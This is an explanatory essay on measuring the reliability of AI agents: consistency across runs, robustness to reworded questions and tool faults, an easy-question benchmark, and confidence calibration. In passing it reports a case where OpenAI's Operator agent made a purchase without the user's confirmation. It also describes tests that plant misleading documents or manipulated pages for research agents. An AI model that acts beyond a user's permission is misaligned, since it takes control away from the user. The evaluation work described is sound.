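Deep research agents search at length and write a report with citations. The path they take is partly visible in the report, because it determines which sources the report cites. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran these agents ten times per question and compared the final answers, individual factual findings and cited web addresses. Their measure of variation is 0 if the runs match exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common. For final answers, it equals the chance that two runs disagree.

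On 20 questions from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark for deep research, two runs of an agent built on a Qwen3 model gave different answers 62% of the time, a variation score of 0.62. The agent scored 0.83 for findings and 0.62 for citations. Its accuracy was only 24%, so when two answers differed, both were often wrong.

To find where the variation starts, Zhai and colleagues took 20 questions from another benchmark and made one part of the agent random at chosen steps, while keeping the rest at temperature zero. Randomness had a larger effect in the agent's reasoning about what it had read than in its search queries or page summaries. It also had a larger effect at earlier steps. Two runs gave different answers 58% of the time when moderate randomness was added to summarising at the first step, compared with 28% at the third.

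Raj and colleagues give more weight to late differences. They argue that early variation may be ordinary exploration, but late variation suggests that the agent still hasn't settled on a course. The two views are compatible. An early detour is harmless if the agent returns to the same evidence, but harmful if it changes everything the agent reads afterwards.

Commercial systems can vary even more in their sources. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same open-ended cybersecurity prompt ten times. A typical report named 162 distinct entities, such as companies, products and hacking groups, and cited 79 web addresses. For each pair of reports, the researchers divided the number of items in both by the number in at least one. The median was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for citations.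 Two typical reports therefore shared about 35 entities but only one or two sources.

The Google results seem to contradict Zhai and colleagues, who found that citations varied less than findings. Converted to their scale, the Google results are about 0.79 for entities and 0.98 for citations. The figure for entities is close to the 0.83 Zhai and colleagues report for findings, so the disagreement is mainly about citations. This is probably because Zhai's team used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and asked questions with definite answers. An open-ended prompt on the live web lets an agent choose from far more pages.

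Two reports can share few sources and both be correct, since different pages can support the same claim. Pykälä and Kaski tested one system on one prompt and don't claim that their figures apply elsewhere. Reports with different contents can also be of similar quality. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents find and organise research papers, ran each system three times. Scores varied more when the agents had to find their own sources than when they all received the same ones, but the strongest and weakest systems stayed broadly the same.

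### Whether varied paths are a fault

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that some variation is desirable. An agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked, and a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. They reply that users should interpret the scores according to their needs, and may exclude path consistency from the total score or use it only for diagnosis.

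In this reply, the team accepts most of the objection, but its default total still includes the measure. Removing it from the GAIA results would change each agent's overall consistency score only slightly, by at most 0.07.

As with pass@*k*, variation is most useful when someone can test the results and keep the best. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had agents try to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems, where one good idea can justify many failed runs. Repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced similar gains when they came from routine engineering, and more varied gains when they came from a new insight.

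Zhai and colleagues found no consistent link between more variation and higher accuracy. They then made their agent write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format and keep only the early search queries that several independent attempts agreed on. Average variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the test had only 20 questions, but there was no sign that reducing variation made the answers worse.

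Auditors have the strongest reason to care about the path. If an agent's steps change from run to run, an auditor who approves one run learns little about the next. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it, and argue that comparing paths would have flagged the missing step. The comparison works only if the agent usually asks. An agent that never asked would look consistent, so auditors also need a rule specifying which steps are required.

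The effect of cost variation on budgeting depends on the number of tasks. If the cost of each task has a coefficient of variation of 50%, the cost of a single task is hard to predict, but the total for 1,000 independent tasks of similar average cost varies by only about 1.6%. A company with that many tasks can plan its total spending, though individual runs may still cause trouble by exceeding a time limit or a spending cap.

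Path variation matters least for a short answer that the user can easily check. A research report is harder to check for omissions. In Pykälä and Kaski's test, the tenth report still added new entities, so a reader who needs broad coverage would do better to combine several runs than to rely on one.

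## Reworded questions, tool faults and changed formats

Repeating a task under identical conditions doesn't show what happens when a user words it differently or a search tool fails. Rabanser and colleagues test this by changing one condition and calculating robustness as:

min(accuracy under the change / baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that scores 60% normally and 45% under the change has a robustness of 0.75. Robustness cannot go above 1, even if the agent does better under the change.

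The team ran three such tests on GAIA. In the paraphrase test, agents received five rewordings of each question, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the fault test, software made tool calls fail at random. In the format test, software changed the layout of questions and tool results, for example by changing the date format. The table gives Princeton University's scores for the seven models compared earlier. The last column is baseline accuracy multiplied by the paraphrase score.

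| Model | Baseline accuracy | Faults | Formats | Paraphrases | Accuracy on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 24% |
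| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 9% |

The 15 agents average 0.97 for tool faults, 0.98 for changed formats and 0.82 for paraphrases. Paraphrase scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, which is enough to change a ranking. One agent outside the table gets 68.5% on the original wording, well ahead of GPT-5.5, but falls behind GPT-5.5 on the paraphrases, where it gets only about 53%.

Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents seem to cope with real technical failures but not with superficial changes in wording. The pattern arises partly because the fault test is much easier than it sounds and some of the paraphrases change more than the wording.

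### What the cap does to the score

Even if a change has no effect on an agent, the agent's measured accuracy will differ slightly between the two conditions because of run-to-run variation. The ratio of the two accuracies might be 0.95 or, just as easily, 1.05. Capping the ratio at 1 lowers 1.05 to 1 but leaves 0.95 unchanged, so the average is 0.975. If the uncapped ratio is normally distributed around 1, the average after capping is below 1 by about 0.4 times the uncapped ratio's standard deviation.

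Weak agents have noisier ratios because the same error is divided by a smaller baseline accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku have the same outcome consistency on GAIA, so their accuracies vary by about the same number of percentage points. With five attempts per question in each condition, the difference between an agent's two accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is 1.4% of Gemini's baseline and 8.5% of Haiku's. If a change affected neither agent, Gemini's ratio would average 0.99 and Haiku's 0.97, and Haiku's would fall below 0.92 about one time in six.

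The τ-bench scores rest on even fewer attempts. The published figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. Haiku's accuracy of 20.5% is 16 successes out of 78 attempts. Princeton University gives format scores of 0.938 for Haiku and 0.919 for GPT-5.5. Haiku's corresponds to 15 successes instead of 16, so losing one success lowered its score by about 0.06. GPT-5.5's corresponds to 57 successes instead of 62, a drop that could also be due to chance.

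Dividing by the baseline also changes which drops look large. Haiku has the lowest paraphrase score of the 15 agents on GAIA, but it lost only about 4 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores higher, at 0.88, even though it lost more than 9 points. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how many more tasks will fail.

An agent can score 1 even if the change affected some of its answers. If it gets ten questions wrong that it previously got right, and ten others right that it previously got wrong, its accuracy stays the same. Comparing results question by question would reveal these differences, although ordinary run-to-run variation would cause some of them.

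*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests based on the European Union's AI Act, used the capped ratio before the Princeton project did, applying it to language models answering reworded multiple-choice questions. Publishing the uncapped ratio with a margin of error would remove the downward bias and show when agents do better after a change, which can be a sign that the change made the task easier.

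### Most injected faults never reach the agent

In the fault test, software called an injector sits between the agent and its tools. It triggers one of seven kinds of fault on 20% of calls. Timeouts make up 30% of faults, internal server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and failed network connections 15%. The other 10% are truncated, malformed or empty responses.

Rabanser and colleagues motivate the test with a research assistant whose search tool reports that the service is unavailable. A robust agent waits and tries again, switches to another search engine if that fails, and mentions the missing source in its report. A brittle one takes the error to mean that there were no results. In the published procedure, however, the injector does the retrying. After triggering a fault it makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If one succeeds, the agent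 receives the normal result after a delay of a fraction of a second. The agent sees a fault only when all three attempts fail, and the chance of that on any call is:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

About 2.1% of calls therefore return a fault to the agent, rather than 20%. In a run of ten calls, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%.

This calculation follows the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, which may differ from the software that ran the tests. In the pseudocode, the retry loop finishes before anything returns to the agent. According to the accompanying text, the agent itself may retry the operation, which would be a harder test.

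If the pseudocode is accurate, near-perfect scores are weak evidence of robustness. At ten calls per run, an agent that failed every time it encountered a fault would still score about 0.81. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.95 would mean, at the same number of calls, that faults ruined about a quarter of the affected runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

The scores of 1.00 suggest that agents usually recover from the faults they see. Fault scores also stay fairly stable across GAIA's difficulty levels, although Gemini and many Claude models take far more actions on hard questions and should meet more faults there. But nine in ten of these faults are plain error messages, which are easy to notice. A truncated page or an empty list of results is more likely to mislead an agent, and only about 2% of ten-call runs would contain a truncated, malformed or empty response.

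GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 is harder to explain. Run-to-run variation is far too small to produce it. Even if every fault made the run fail, the model would have to make about 23 calls per run to lose 38% of its successes. According to Princeton University, the model lost nothing under faults on τ-bench. It may make many calls on GAIA and stop at the first error, or something else may have gone wrong in the GAIA runs.

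*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) passed tool faults straight to the agent. It used 20 tasks in simulated calendars, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and caused up to a fifth of tool calls to fail. With faults, the success rate of a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting fell by 7.5%. The success rate of a more elaborate agent, which also writes reflections on its own failures, fell by 10%. The simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met, and the elaborate one from 35 of 52.

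These results come from older models and only two runs per setting, but they show how much the injector's retries matter. The simple design recovered from 81% of faults. An agent with the same recovery rate would score about 0.96 on the Princeton test if it made ten calls per run, which would make it look almost unaffected by faults.

Rabanser and colleagues mention authentication faults in their summary of the protocol, but their list of seven kinds of fault doesn't include any. Retrying doesn't fix an expired login, so including one would test whether the agent can find another route to the answer.

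### Small changes in format

The format test changes both the question and the results that tools return. In the paper's example for GAIA, a question about the population of Paris on a certain date becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." The software put the city's name in lower case, wrote out the date and added "please" and "thank you". On τ-bench, the software renames database fields, changes 14:00 to 2:00 PM and wraps each response in an extra layer of structure. The agent must also use new names when it calls a tool, and the software translates them back so that the tool still works.

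No agent scores below 0.91 for handling changed formats on GAIA, and eight of the 15 score 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues used the middle of three intensity settings. The strongest setting also abbreviates field names, adds irrelevant context and surrounds web pages with clutter such as headers and footers, which is closer to what an agent meets on the open web. They acknowledge that their changes cover only part of what happens in practice, and leave out new versions of a tool's interface and documents whose layout shifts.

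Other tests suggest that harder changes would lower the scores. In a study of 21 models, most of them small, changing what the agents observed reduced accuracy by less than 5%, but changing how the environment responded to their actions reduced it by roughly 30%.

The scaffold, the software around the model, may affect format scores as much as the model does. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* gives scores for 12 agents tested before the team repaired its scaffold. Four of them scored below 0.80 for formats, with a low of 0.67. The repairs fixed several tool faults, including a missing component that had made the agent fail every question with an Excel file. Comparisons with scores from after the repairs are rough because the models also differ.

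### Paraphrases that change the question

For the paraphrase test, the team told GPT-4o to imitate the way people really type, with abbreviations, lower-case letters, small typos, sentence fragments and phrases such as "I think", while keeping all the original information. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases once, and every agent received the same ones. The published procedure then only removes stray formatting and discards paraphrases shorter than ten characters. It does not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

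The paper's example shows why such a check would help. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. An agent has to identify the country, then its capital, and then find the latest census figure. One paraphrase says that the tower is in France and asks "whats the population of paris according to recent census data", so the agent no longer has to do the first two steps. It also asks for recent data instead of the most recent, so an older census might seem acceptable.

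Another paraphrase asks for the population of "the capital city where eiffel tower is" without naming the country. This works only because the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. A question about Madrid reworded to ask about "the capital city where the Sagrada Família is" would have no clear answer, because the Sagrada Família is in Barcelona.

A paraphrase that gives away a step makes the question easier and can hide an agent's weakness, while one that loses a detail makes it harder and can make a sound agent look fragile. Lost details do particular harm under GAIA's strict grading. If a paraphrase of the acne question dropped the dates, an agent could find a different trial and report its enrolment correctly, but the grader would mark it wrong, as happens when the answer key is faulty. The low scores therefore reflect both agents' sensitivity to wording and the paraphraser's mistakes, in unknown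 proportions.

It is hard to guarantee that a reworded question keeps its meaning, because this depends on the task. Replacing "most recent" with "recent" is harmless in conversation but can change the answer to a question about a census. An automatic comparison may rate two questions as nearly identical even though they have different answers. Even simple rules for altering text can go wrong. *perturber* (2026), a software tool with 68 standard ways of altering a text, measures whether each one preserves meaning, and these measurements revealed two defects in the tool's own alterations.

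The format test also rewords GAIA's questions, but by fixed rules, and agents do almost as well as on the originals. Lower-case letters and misplaced politeness are therefore probably not the main cause of the drops, though this evidence is indirect. GPT-4o's looser rewriting adds fragments and hedges and sometimes changes the request, and any of these could lead an agent to search for the wrong thing.

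However, superficial changes do lower the accuracy of language models without tools. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that changes to the surface form of the text had the largest effect. Commercial models lost about as much accuracy as openly available ones. Brittlebench reports the drop in accuracy on the worst version in each group of changes, a harsher measure than Princeton's average over five paraphrases. An average of 0.82 could mean that every paraphrase lowers an agent's score a little, or that one in five makes it fail completely.

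People could settle much of this by checking the paraphrases. Five paraphrases for each of GAIA's 165 questions come to 825, and comparing two versions of a question takes far less time than answering it.

### Why rewording hurts more on GAIA

Paraphrases lower agents' scores less on τ-bench than on GAIA. Princeton University's combined scores, which average the two benchmarks, imply a mean paraphrase score of about 0.90 on τ-bench, compared with 0.82 on GAIA. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude 3 Haiku, the most sensitive agent on GAIA, lost anything on τ-bench. The gap was similar before the scaffold repairs, when the mean was 0.81 on GAIA and 0.91 on τ-bench, though the τ-bench figure, from Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers a slightly different set of agents.

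Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent has a small set of valid actions, so a reworded request leads to similar tool calls. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for something else, and each later step builds on the misreading. Gupta's results fit this account. In those simulated environments, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests contained rewordings, irrelevant details and corrections partway through, a robustness of 0.91.

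Some of the gap may have a simpler explanation. In τ-bench, an agent can ask the simulated customer for a missing date or flight number, or look up the booking. An agent working on GAIA has no user to ask if the paraphrase loses a detail. If this difference matters, the τ-bench scores partly reflect the chance to ask, and an agent on the open web would become more robust if it could check unclear requests with its user.

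Agents might also do better on GAIA's original wording because it matches copies of the questions online. The repairs to the scaffold included blocking common sites that host the answers, but the average paraphrase score barely changed, so looking up answers probably explains little of the drop. A model could still have memorised a question and its answer during training, and might recall them less easily when the wording changes.

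### Noisy and conflicting evidence

The Princeton tests leave the information an agent needs in place and add no sources that contradict it. Real searches often turn up conflicting sources. For example, a registry might list 90 people in the acne trial while an old news article gives the number originally planned, and the agent has to decide which to believe.

*DRNOISE* (2026) isolates this problem by giving a research agent a fixed collection of documents that contains the truthful records, then adding one document that directly states a different answer. The added document resembles a normal business or operational report, with nothing obvious to mark it as wrong. The task, the truthful records and the search tool stay the same.

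This one document cut the accuracy of MiroFlow, a research-agent framework running GPT-5.4, by 48 percentage points. MiroFlow's robustness on the Princeton formula would be at most 0.52, even if it had answered every question correctly without the document. That is lower than any of the 15 agents' scores for faults, formats or paraphrases on GAIA. The test is deliberately hard, because the document states the false answer outright while the agent may have to work out the true one from records. But people rely on research agents for this kind of judgment.

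*DeepStress* (2026) also controls the quality of the documents that search agents retrieve, and separates the ways they fail. An agent may give a wrong answer, say that it is uncertain, give no final answer or run out of tool calls. The Princeton ratio treats all of these as equal losses of accuracy. But an agent that reports a conflict between its sources is much more useful to a user than one that confidently repeats the false figure. *DeepStress* describes several related benchmarks that corrupt tool outputs or plant manipulated pages, so they are closer to tests of resistance to attack.

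In Meta's Gaia2 benchmark, the environment changes while the agent is working. Meta introduced the benchmark in *ARE* (2025), a report on a platform for building simulated environments with their own applications, tools and rules. *Gaia2* (2026) explains that the tasks, like GAIA's, are meant to be simple for people, but events happen whether or not the agent has finished its current step. The agent has to notice new information, meet deadlines, cope with noise, resolve unclear requests and sometimes work with other agents.

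Gaia2 tests a kind of robustness that a before-and-after ratio misses. An agent that retries a failed call three times may succeed in the Princeton fault test, where the only time limit on GAIA is ten minutes per task. In Gaia2, the delay from those retries could make the agent miss an event it needed to respond to.

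## Easy questions that must be answered right every time

When an agent fails a GAIA question, the cause may be the search engine, a slow page, a tool or the model itself. Another approach is to test the model without tools on questions that most people find easy, and expect a right answer every time. Even a 3% error rate matters on such questions, so the test's designers must be sure that the model, not a flaw in the test, caused the errors.

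### Old benchmarks without the faulty questions

Developers often retire a benchmark once the best models score 90% to 95%, assuming that bad questions cause most of the remaining errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption on samples from 15 older benchmarks of school mathematics, logic, reading and similar skills. They gave the questions to several models and manually checked every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

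The assumption was partly right, since faults in the benchmarks had caused 48% of the models' errors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 91% on HotpotQA, the benchmark that Mehta used to compare agents' paths. The team removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions and 66 of 250 HotpotQA questions. But the errors that remained were real, and OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, still got two of the 274 remaining GSM8K problems wrong at its highest reasoning setting.

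Some of these failures followed a pattern. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that 4,422 students riding six to a bus need 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 even though 737 is already a whole number. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems with a prime number as the answer.

The cleaned sets are small, some with only about 100 questions. A model that gets 100 out of 100 could still have a true error rate of almost 3%, at 95% confidence. The error counts also don't show whether a model would fail the same question again.

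Newer models have replaced all those that Vendrow and colleagues tested, but evaluators still retire benchmarks early. According to its *MATH 500* page, Vals AI no longer runs this mathematics test on new models because scores have saturated, with the top model at 96.4%. Much harder tests also still contain faulty questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of that benchmark's problems.

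### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test designed for this purpose. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions come with an image. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

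Each family began with a seed question that tested a single skill. The team kept only seeds that were simple to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to answer the seed wrong at least once in four tries. The writers then made four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or details of the image. At least one model had to fail each variant too, and by then the panel had grown to seven models. This produced 315 complete families.

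Four people answered each seed using only pen and paper or a blank notepad. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the seed. After an audit, it removed another 115 for ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. It then cut one variant from each remaining family. The team keeps 432 of the 544 questions private so that developers can't train on them.

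People answered the surviving seeds correctly 90.8% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues attribute all 50 misses to the people rather than the questions. "Easy" therefore means that most people can solve a question in a minute or so, even if they sometimes get it wrong. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on every question would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because people tried only the seeds, once each, and nobody measured their consistency. On SimpleBench, an earlier set of trick questions, nine people scored a similar 84%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page.

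### Sixteen correct answers

Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the question's score is:

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

This is the same estimator as before, with *n* = 6 and *k* = 4. A question scores 1 if all six answers are right, 0.33 if five are, 0.07 if four are, and 0 otherwise.

Family pass^4 is the product of the pass^4 scores of a family's four questions. It estimates the chance that a model attempting each question four times gets all 16 answers right. One wrong answer among the model's 24 answers to a family's questions cuts the score from 1 to 0.33. A second wrong answer cuts it to 0.07 if it is on the same question and to 0.11 if it is on another.

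Kelly and colleagues compare family pass^4 with family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. They call the difference the Family Reliability Gap and interpret it as how often a model that can solve a family fails to do so reliably. But a model gets full marks on family pass@4 if it always solves one of the four questions, even if it never solves the other three. All 18 models score at least 98.5% on it, so the gap is nearly the same as 100% minus family pass^4.

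The table shows nine of the 18 models, each at its highest tested reasoning setting.

| Model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
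| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models have accuracies of 96% to 98% and average 85.8% on family pass^4. Small differences in accuracy become large differences in family pass^4 because all 16 answers must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on accuracy and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which only Anthropic's models produced. Counting Opus's refusals and its few cut-off answers as correct would raise its family pass^4 to 67.4%.

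The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a pass@4 and pass^4 only 0.4 points apart, so it nearly always gets the same result when it tries a question again. Most of its errors come from about a dozen questions that it gets wrong almost every time. This doesn't fit well with Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability. Compared with Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol solves slightly more questions at least once but is less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model failed in all six attempts, and half from questions with mixed results.

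### Failures cluster on single questions

If a model had the same independent chance of error on every attempt, its family pass^4 would be its accuracy raised to the 16th power. A second estimate, pass^4 raised to the fourth power, allows errors to cluster on particular questions but treats the four questions in a family as independent.

| Model | All 16 attempts independent | Only the four questions independent | Actual family pass^4 |
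|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

The first estimate is far too low because repeated attempts at a question tend to fail together. The second is close for the stronger models, so failing one question does little to predict how a model will do on the other three. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error have errors on just one question.

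Different models often fail the same variant of a question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. The models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 attempts on the other three combined. The team had checked this family by hand and found the task and answers sound.

The variants in a family are therefore not always equally hard, although seeds and variants have similar scores on average. They also differ more than paraphrases do. In the neon sign's family, one question asks for the colours of all the vowels and another for the second consonant of every word, each with a new image and a new answer. A model may fail one of these because its image is harder, rather than because of the wording. Family pass^4 measures whether a model has mastered a small group of related tasks, while the Princeton project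 tests rewordings of a single question.

### Seeing and reasoning

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. Weak models are overrepresented in these figures, since the two weakest gave a third of all the wrong answers. Vision is not clearly a special weakness for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 90.2% on vision families and 88.9% on reasoning and language families, though there are only 18 of the latter.

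People had the opposite pattern. Counting objects and reading text in images were among their easiest tasks, and their hardest was logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

More reasoning mainly makes a model more consistent. At its low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 reasoning tokens per question and had a family pass^4 of 74.3%. At its highest setting, it wrote an average of 204 tokens and scored 92.4%. Its pass@4 was 97.9% at both settings, so it solved the same share of questions at least once, but with more reasoning it solved nearly all of them every time.

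Raising effort helps much more on text and symbols than on images. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks when the team raised its effort from low to high, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Across the 18 models, the average gain was 28.5 points for tasks with strict rules about the answer and 1.9 points for counting objects. This is probably because a model can check a list of letters step by step, while further reasoning doesn't help much if it misread the picture.

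Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored about the same overall at both reasoning settings, and Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9% with more reasoning. Depending on the model and the task, users who pay for long reasoning on every simple question may be wasting money.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Some model had already failed each seed and variant in the exam, so the exam's failure rates are weak evidence about easy questions in general. A model could answer 999 of every 1,000 ordinary easy questions correctly and still do badly on a test made up of questions like the one it missed. Estimating an everyday failure rate would require knowing how many easy questions the panel answered correctly for each one it got wrong.

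The selection still makes sense for comparing models. If the best models fail one ordinary easy question in 1,000, a random set of 544 would produce almost no errors, too few to tell them apart. None of the 18 models was on the panel, and 16 of them came out after the team had finished writing questions. But the 18 models' answers influenced the later audit and the choice of which variant to cut from each family. When the audit flagged no variant in a family, the team cut the one with the highest pass rate, which probably lowered the models' scores a little.

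The panel may also have affected the ranking. Three of its seven members were Google models, three were Anthropic models and only one, GPT-5.5, came from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same developer, the questions are harder for Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI has three of the top four places, and the results can't show how much of that lead is due to the panel. Other possible biases seem smaller. Gemini made most of the images, but OpenAI's models did best on the image questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and an audit by Claude Fable 5.2 found that only 3% of those marked wrong might have been right.

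Future versions will probably also be biased towards questions that models fail. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a public competition, open until December 15, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If Google keeps replacing solved questions with these, a lower score on the next version won't mean that models have become less reliable.

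*NESSiE* (2026) applies a similar design to information security, with very simple cases about who may see or use what. It treats a perfect score as necessary but not sufficient for deploying a model, and even the best models fall short. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict for Google's exam, since the people who answered its seed questions would not have met that standard either.

### From single answers to agents

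The exam gives models one question at a time and no tools, so their errors can't come from a search engine or a scaffold. Some of these errors would matter to an agent, which can misread a chart on a web page and reach a wrong answer even if every search and tool call worked. Failing to pick out the third letter of each word in a text would matter less, because an agent that can run code can do that with a line of Python, though code is less help with counting mugs in a photograph.

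Rojas argues that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks as its errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if errors were independent and any one of them ruined the task. The exam gives some support for independence, since failing one question had almost no bearing on failing a related one. But the exam's questions were chosen because models fail them, unlike the steps in an ordinary task, and agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back. The exam doesn't test this kind of recovery or the variation that live search adds.

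Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more consistent than GPT-5.5 in the Princeton project's GAIA results, but less consistent on the exam, where its pass^4 was 73.1% against 79.2% for GPT-5.5. Their accuracies on the exam were almost equal, at 83.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.5% for GPT-5.5. Both models were on the panel that helped select the exam questions, and GPT-5.5 ran on the exam with a very high reasoning setting that the Princeton team does not appear to have used. Two models with different settings are weak evidence, but they give no reason to assume that a model that is consistent on simple questions will also be consistent as a web agent.

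## Confidence: does the agent know when it is wrong?

GPT-5.5 gets about 63% of GAIA's questions right, but its wrong answers can look just like its right ones. A user who checks every answer loses much of the time the agent saved. If the agent reported low confidence on the answers most likely to be wrong, the user could check only those.

### Asking the agent after the run

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues show the agent the full record of the run and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its answer is correct. On GAIA, they also ask it to consider whether it found clear and reliable information, whether anything went wrong, whether the question was ambiguous, whether the answer has the right format, and whether it checked several sources. The agent must reply with only a number. If the software can't read a number in the reply, it estimates one from the errors that occurred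 during the run.

The request defines the confidence scale in words, such as "good confidence, minor doubts" for 61 to 80, but doesn't define a score of 70 as a 70% chance of being right. An agent whose answers in that range are right 95% of the time would therefore look under-confident, although it followed the instructions.

Researchers could also estimate confidence by having a second model judge the record of a run, training a program on past runs to predict which ones fail, or looking at the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Rabanser and colleagues rejected these methods as impractical for most users, because a judge adds cost and delay, a trained predictor needs many graded runs, and providers of the leading models don't reveal those probabilities. Self-assessment is the cheapest option, but they go too far in calling it the only method available through standard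 interfaces, since anyone can pay for a judge or run the agent several times and compare its answers.

### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose Agent C and Agent D answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Agent C's confidence varies from question to question, while Agent D always reports 70% confidence.

| Questions | Result | Agent C's confidence | Agent D's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
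| 1 to 5 | Right | 90% | 70% |
| 6 and 7 | Right | 80% | 70% |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | 80% | 70% |

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate. The software sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

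Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Agent C was right on all five answers it gave with 90% confidence, a gap of 10 points. It was right on two of the five it gave with 80% confidence, a gap of 40 points. Its calibration error is therefore 0.25. Agent D gave 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time, so its error is 0.

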